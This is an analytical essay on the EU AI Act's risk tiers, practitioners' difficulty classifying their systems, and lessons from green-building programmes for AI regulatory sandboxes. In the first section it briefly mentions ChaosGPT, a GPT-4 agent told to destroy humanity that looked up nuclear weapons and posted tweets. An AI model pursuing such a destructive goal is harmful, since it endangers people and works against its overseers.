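Ranking vendors by risk assumes that someone can estimate the harm. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that nobody can do this for some AI systems. Fry follows Julia Black in distinguishing risks, which people can measure at least roughly, from unmeasurable uncertainties. The most capable general-purpose models may have effects that nobody has thought of and whose probabilities nobody can calculate, and Fry says it makes little sense to call these risks.

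This is a good objection to any ranking presented as a calculation, but it is weaker against the Act. The precautionary principle allows a legislature to restrict something without knowing how likely it is to cause harm, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Fry's example is also weak. A developer used GPT-4 to run an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. The agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. People had imagined this kind of malicious use long before, so it was hardly an "unknown unknown".

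Fry also argues that risk categories reproduce inequality, because they reflect the views of the people with the power to draw them up. Fry mentions a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned a disproportionate number of pictures of black women. The same bias can fall under very different rules depending on where it appears. The Act does not list ordinary search engines as a high-risk use, although the EU's separate platform law requires the largest ones to assess their risks. If a CV-screening tool learned the same prejudice, the high-risk rules would apply in full.

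Losing a job may be worse than seeing an offensive search result, as a defender of the tiers could argue, but Fry wants legislators to justify such judgements openly. The paper does not measure how much harm the tiers miss. Fry also says at one point that the Act treats AI deciding access to education as an "unacceptable" risk, but elsewhere gives the correct category, high-risk.

Fry, who relies heavily on Black and Baldwin, would add responsive regulation and a larger role for third parties. Fry names Kathryn Henne as supervisor but gives no institution, so the paper does not establish a link with RegNet. Fry does not cite van der Heijden, although in his 2019 review he makes a similar point about risk scores that hide who bears the harm.

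Gasiola and colleagues are more hopeful about measurement. In their legal and conceptual analysis, classification has two steps. Legislators first weigh the possible harm to people's rights against the system's purpose, then weigh the benefit of regulating it against the burden. Purpose matters, for example, for emotion recognition at work, which the Act generally bans but allows for medical or safety reasons, classifying it as high-risk. Gasiola and colleagues think numbers can inform this weighing if the severity of the harm comes first.

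The numbers still depend on choices that the Act leaves open. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a probability means little unless the event it refers to is specified. Suppose a CV tool wrongly rejects one applicant in every 1,000, and the errors are independent. Each applicant has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly rejected, but there is a more than 99% chance that the tool will wrongly reject at least one person in a pool of 5,000. Vendors would presumably quote the first figure, while a trade union would quote the second. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk in any document from the Act's original impact assessment to the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

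They warn that companies left to choose the method could engage in "risk hacking", arranging the measurement so that the system falls into a lower tier. Companies already have an opportunity to do this under Article 6(3), which lets the provider decide whether its listed system poses a significant risk.

### How well practitioners classify their systems

The Act's risk categories may be hard to apply even though they are fixed. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) gave 78 employees of a company with over 100,000 staff a web tool that turns the Act's classification rules into a series of questions. Eleven of them classified a real AI system from their own work while the researchers watched. Ten of the eleven later answered a questionnaire, and only half of those who gave an opinion had felt confident using the tool by themselves.

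The other 67 worked unobserved, and 21 of them (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine said they had trouble deciding whether other EU product laws covered their system and required a third-party assessment. There are 20 such laws, and few engineers know them in detail. Participants in the observed group also struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component". When asked about prohibited practices, several considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for.

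The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the 21 may have reached the right answer and some of the confident participants may have been wrong. All three researchers list Siemens as an affiliation and evaluated a tool they had designed, so their favourable findings about its help features deserve some caution. The Commission has since published guidelines on what counts as an AI system, and the Omnibus has narrowed the definition of a safety component, so classification may now be somewhat easier.

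Even so, the results suggest that the two routes into the high-risk category differ a lot in legal certainty. A CV-screening vendor can find recruitment on the list in a few minutes, but a manufacturer that puts AI in a machine may need a lawyer who knows the relevant product law. Both would probably find it even harder to estimate the probability and severity of harm, so the study is a poor argument for replacing the categories with scores.

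Schnitzer and colleagues mention the problems of risk-based regulation only briefly, citing Henry Rothstein, while Gasiola and colleagues rely on Black, Baldwin and Macenaite. Neither discussion refers to van der Heijden.

### The case for fixed categories

A vendor that can look up its duties can budget for them before it writes any code, and the employers who buy from it know what to expect. Fixed categories are also easy to apply, at least for listed uses, because neither the vendor nor the authority has to model harm to know which rules apply. Officials also have less discretion, so a company has less to gain by lobbying them or adjusting its figures. Gasiola and colleagues' warning about risk hacking is probably the best argument for fixed categories in the recent research, although they do not present it as one.

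An elected parliament that debates a list in public also has a stronger democratic claim to decide which harms count than an inspectorate that adjusts weights in a spreadsheet. Van der Heijden's preference for deliberation partly supports this argument, although he means more by deliberation than a parliamentary vote.

The drawback is that a category drawn in advance will include many harmless systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought the EU more time. Legislators conceded part of this criticism when they narrowed the definition of a safety component, saying the old one could extend the category further than the risk justified. The definition no longer covers AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance, unless a failure would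 endanger health or safety.

The exemption in Article 6(3) is the Act's other remedy for false positives, though it probably creates some false negatives. In 2026, legislators kept the duty to register these exemptions but simplified the form. National authorities can request the reasoning behind any exemption. Once the Annex III rules apply in December 2027, checking the reasoning in a random sample would be a cheap way to estimate how many vendors classify their systems honestly.

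## Studies of voluntary programmes and their lessons for AI sandboxes

Companies must follow the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, but they can choose whether to enter one of its regulatory sandboxes. Van der Heijden's studies of green buildings are more relevant to that choice than his reviews of risk-based regulation, because they examine which firms join voluntary programmes and what happens to the rest.

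### Three studies of green buildings

A voluntary programme asks its members to do more than the law requires, usually in return for recognition or support. Van der Heijden's examples include Green Star, which certifies buildings throughout Australia. Its standards go well beyond the National Construction Code, and developers who meet them can use the certificate to market their buildings.

In a 2014 study of 31 policy experiments in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States, van der Heijden found that the experiments attracted moderate to substantial numbers of participants but produced few highly sustainable buildings, whether new or retrofitted. He scored the experiments on a four-point scale to find patterns, then used these as a starting point for a more descriptive analysis. He concluded that flaws in the policy design process might explain part of the gap between participation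 and results. A programme could, for instance, recruit many developers by accepting a pledge, then do nothing when they failed to build.

He later studied 35 voluntary programmes in Australia, India, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United States, drawing on documents and over 200 interviews. *Why we need to look beyond frontrunners in urban climate governance* (Wageningen University, 2017) reports the results as he presented them at a seminar in London. The people running the programmes focused on attracting leaders and assumed that laggards would follow once the leaders had shown good results. The programmes attracted leaders, but laggards did not follow.

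Two of the theories he used suggest why. According to diffusion of innovations theory, a new practice passes from a few early adopters to a cautious majority and finally to the laggards. In club theory, a programme is a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits that outsiders cannot have. But if a green certificate is valuable because few buildings have one, each new member makes it slightly less valuable, and the last owners to join gain the least. Van der Heijden himself concluded that property firms differ too much from one another for voluntary programmes to achieve radical change.

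*From leaders to majority* (van der Heijden, 2018), the third study, covers nine Australian schemes for low-carbon buildings and describes the frontrunner paradox. An experiment needs frontrunners to try out an unproven idea, but if it focuses on them too strongly, its lessons may not suit the majority, and then nobody can scale it up. For example, a developer of prestige office towers might show that large corporate tenants will pay extra for a certified building, but this is little help to the owner of a 1970s suburban block who rents to small firms on short leases. Van der Heijden says the paradox provides only a "partial explanation" of why the nine schemes had not yet spread beyond a small group of leaders.

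### Overlapping samples and missing control groups

The three studies cover 75 cases in total, but probably far fewer different programmes. Australia appears in all three studies, and the Netherlands and the United States in two. Van der Heijden had already examined fifteen Australian schemes, interviewing over fifty people, in *Is new governance the silver bullet?* (2013). In a post for the Australian news site The Fifth Estate, he refers to 60 programmes in the same six countries as the 35 programmes. He seems to have built one collection of cases and analysed different parts of it, so the studies should not count as three independent confirmations.

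Only four of the 60 programmes performed well enough for van der Heijden to call them promising. He blames administrators, participants, the media and civil-society organisations for a "leadership delusion" that hides how few performed well.

The studies have no control groups, so they cannot show how much difference a programme made. Suppose that owners enrol 100 buildings and make ten of them highly sustainable. The programme may have caused all ten improvements or none, depending on what the owners would have done without it. Interviewers can ask them, but an owner who advertises the certificate has a reason to credit the programme.

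The studies are better evidence on whether laggards follow leaders, since a researcher doesn't need a control group to see who joined a programme. If laggards failed to follow in several dozen programmes, nobody should assume that they will in the next one. But an owner who copied a leader's insulation without joining would not be counted, so the leaders may have had more effect than the membership lists show.

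### How an AI sandbox works

Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act set out the basic rules for AI regulatory sandboxes. Suppose the reluctant founder of Bramble, the five-person vendor of CV-screening software, reconsiders and applies to one.

Article 58 of the EU AI Act requires sandboxes to be open to any provider or prospective provider that meets transparent and fair criteria. The authority must tell Bramble its decision within three months. As a small firm, Bramble can take part for free, apart from any exceptional costs. It may also apply together with an employer that wants to use the tool.

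Bramble and the authority then agree a sandbox plan, which describes the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methods and requirements. They might decide to spend six months testing the tool for bias on old job applications. The time limit must suit the project's complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it.

During the test, the authority advises Bramble on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Ahern (2025) explains in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that a test can be a supervised simulation or a small trial with real users. For a trial in real-world conditions, Bramble and the authority must also agree on safeguards. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk, and can end it permanently if Bramble has no effective way to reduce that risk.

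At the end of the sandbox, Bramble receives an exit report on its activities, results and lessons. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the outside organisations that assess some high-risk systems) must take the report "positively into account" and speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. This may help Bramble less than other participants, because vendors of CV tools carry out their own conformity assessment.

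Authorities cannot fine Bramble under the AI Act for what it does in the sandbox if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith. But Ahern thinks the better reading is that the Act's relevant requirements still apply, so an authority could find that Bramble had broken them. Data protection, equality and consumer law also apply. If the test harms a job applicant, Bramble remains liable under EU and national law. Ahern suggests requiring participants to take out insurance for such claims.

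Completing the sandbox also does not create a presumption of conformity, which would mean that authorities treat the tool as meeting the Act's requirements unless someone shows otherwise. Providers get that presumption by following harmonised standards, but the standards bodies have not yet published most of them. A presumption for sandbox participants would save them from proving the same things twice. It could also make a product look safer than it is, which critics of financial sandboxes call "risk-washing".

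### One known sandbox and a later deadline

Every member state must have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing on the Act. States can meet this duty by sharing one. The 2026 amendments postponed the deadline by a year.

Only Spain had a working sandbox at the last published count. Marcelin (2026) gave that figure in April, in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, but it comes from Ahern, whose information dates from June 2025. Ahern found that five other countries were setting up sandboxes, four had announced firm intentions and 16 had no detailed public plans. The total is 26 because the list leaves out Greece. Other sandboxes may well have opened since June 2025.

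The Spanish authorities received 44 applications for their pilot, chose 12 and began testing in April 2025. They wanted a variety of high-risk systems, and those chosen included a credit-risk tool, a facial recognition system and software that checks job applications against the job's requirements. The degree of innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the selection score.

The amendments also allow the Commission's AI Office to set up a sandbox at EU level. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, small firms and small mid-caps (companies that have outgrown the small-firm category) will have priority there.

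The Commission's detailed rules for all these sandboxes were still in draft when Marcelin wrote. On 4 December 2026, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that such sandboxes may offer temporary exemptions from legal requirements. The agreement is only a recommendation, so it does not change what an AI sandbox can offer under the Act. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, nevertheless sees the proposal behind it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

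### How far the comparison holds

Van der Heijden's studies are about buildings, so applying them to AI sandboxes is an inference. Ahern makes a related point about financial sandboxes, which she says help "the chosen few, not the many". However, she is describing their cost and limited places, not laggards failing to follow leaders.

Both kinds of scheme are voluntary, so the number of participants is a poor measure of success. Spain's 44 applications show that companies wanted to take part, but not that anyone's software became safer. Similarly, the membership of the 31 building experiments was a poor guide to how many good buildings would result. Ahern and Marcelin both warn that providers may seek out the least strict sandbox, so the busiest one in Europe might also be the most lenient.

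A more useful measure would be how many participants later pass a conformity assessment without major changes, compared with similar firms that did not take part. Spain could compare its participants with the 32 applicants it turned down, but the authorities presumably chose the stronger projects, which would make the sandbox look better than it was. An authority with more suitable applicants than places could fill some places by lottery, which would give it the kind of control group that the building studies lacked.

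The main difference is that a sandbox helps firms comply with binding law, whereas the building programmes encouraged owners to do more than the law required. The owner of an old office block could ignore Green Star, but a company that launches a CV-screening tool in 2028 will have to meet the high-risk requirements whether or not it has used a sandbox. Those requirements will apply to laggards even if they never imitate the leaders, so van der Heijden's most discouraging finding matters much less here. The difference is smaller for now, because the rules for listed uses apply only from December 2027 and today's participants are preparing early by choice.

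Sandboxes also avoid the problem with exclusive rewards. A building certificate loses some of its appeal when everyone has one, but advice on how to test for bias is just as useful after a competitor has read it. A participant might still want to keep the advice to itself, especially if the advice reveals how its product works.

The other half of the frontrunner paradox, that lessons from leaders may not suit the majority, could apply in full. The law gives Bramble a reason to read a compliance guide, but Bramble still has no employee who can run a bias test. A guide based on the experience of firms with data scientists and lawyers may be of little use to a firm with neither.

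Another difference is that the building schemes tested the policy itself, and a government could have changed the policy's design if it failed. In an AI sandbox, the firm tests a product against requirements that legislators have already adopted. Van der Heijden's criticisms of policy design therefore apply mainly to how authorities run a sandbox, including whom they admit and what they publish. They are of very little use in judging whether the Act's requirements are good.

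### Who joins and who learns

The Act gives small firms priority, but this may not solve the frontrunner problem, because small firms are not necessarily laggards. A sandbox could fill all its places with small firms and still admit only frontrunners. Alder, the CV-screening vendor that tests every release, has 200 staff and would probably count as a small or medium-sized enterprise under the EU's definition, which covers firms with fewer than 250. It would then have the same priority as Bramble and a much better application.

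Selection criteria may make this more likely. Spain gave applicants points for innovation, and Ahern cites OECD advice that sandboxes work best for products close to the market. Both favour firms with sophisticated, nearly finished systems. Companies may also stay away for fear of revealing trade secrets or showing the regulator how far they are from complying. The founder of Bramble would probably not apply at all without the change of heart.

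The largest and most capable companies may not join either. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence from people who advise on the Act that well-resourced firms may prefer to rely on their lawyers and the ordinary conformity assessment, because a sandbox could prolong and duplicate the work. Cost might also deter them, since the Commission's draft rules would let authorities recover costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. AI sandboxes might therefore attract mostly ambitious small firms that are confident about their products, unlike the building programmes.

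There is little research on what sandboxes achieve, and most of it concerns finance. In Britain, which opened the first financial sandbox in 2016, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after they entered. This does not show whether firms outside the sandbox learned anything. Ahern also cites a World Bank review from 2020, in which policymakers gave mixed reports on whether sandboxes had increased competition. The review found that sandboxes use a lot of staff time, and that innovation hubs, where regulators answer firms' questions without supervising a test, may help far more small companies.

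Capacity will probably limit AI sandboxes in the same way. In *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem*, Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025) warn that shortages of staff, expertise and infrastructure could reduce the quality of guidance and the number of projects admitted. They recommend that countries pool their resources in joint sandboxes. Even if all 27 EU member states ran a sandbox the size of Spain's pilot, they would have room for only 324 systems at a time, so most vendors will have to learn from sandboxes second-hand.

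Publishing the lessons addresses the frontrunner problem better, because it can help firms that would never apply or get in. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published compliance guidelines in December 2025 based on its early experience with the sandbox. Because the sandbox included a varied group of systems, the guidelines should be relevant to more industries, though not necessarily to less capable firms. Exit reports would add useful detail, but the Act allows an authority to publish one only if the participant agrees, and a company whose test went badly has little reason to agree.

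Nobody appears to have studied whether vendors outside the Spanish sandbox use the guidelines. AESIA could find out fairly cheaply by giving the guidelines to a few companies like Bramble and checking whether the documentation they produce would satisfy an inspector. If firms without specialist staff could not follow the guidelines, the agency would still have time to rewrite them before the high-risk rules apply.
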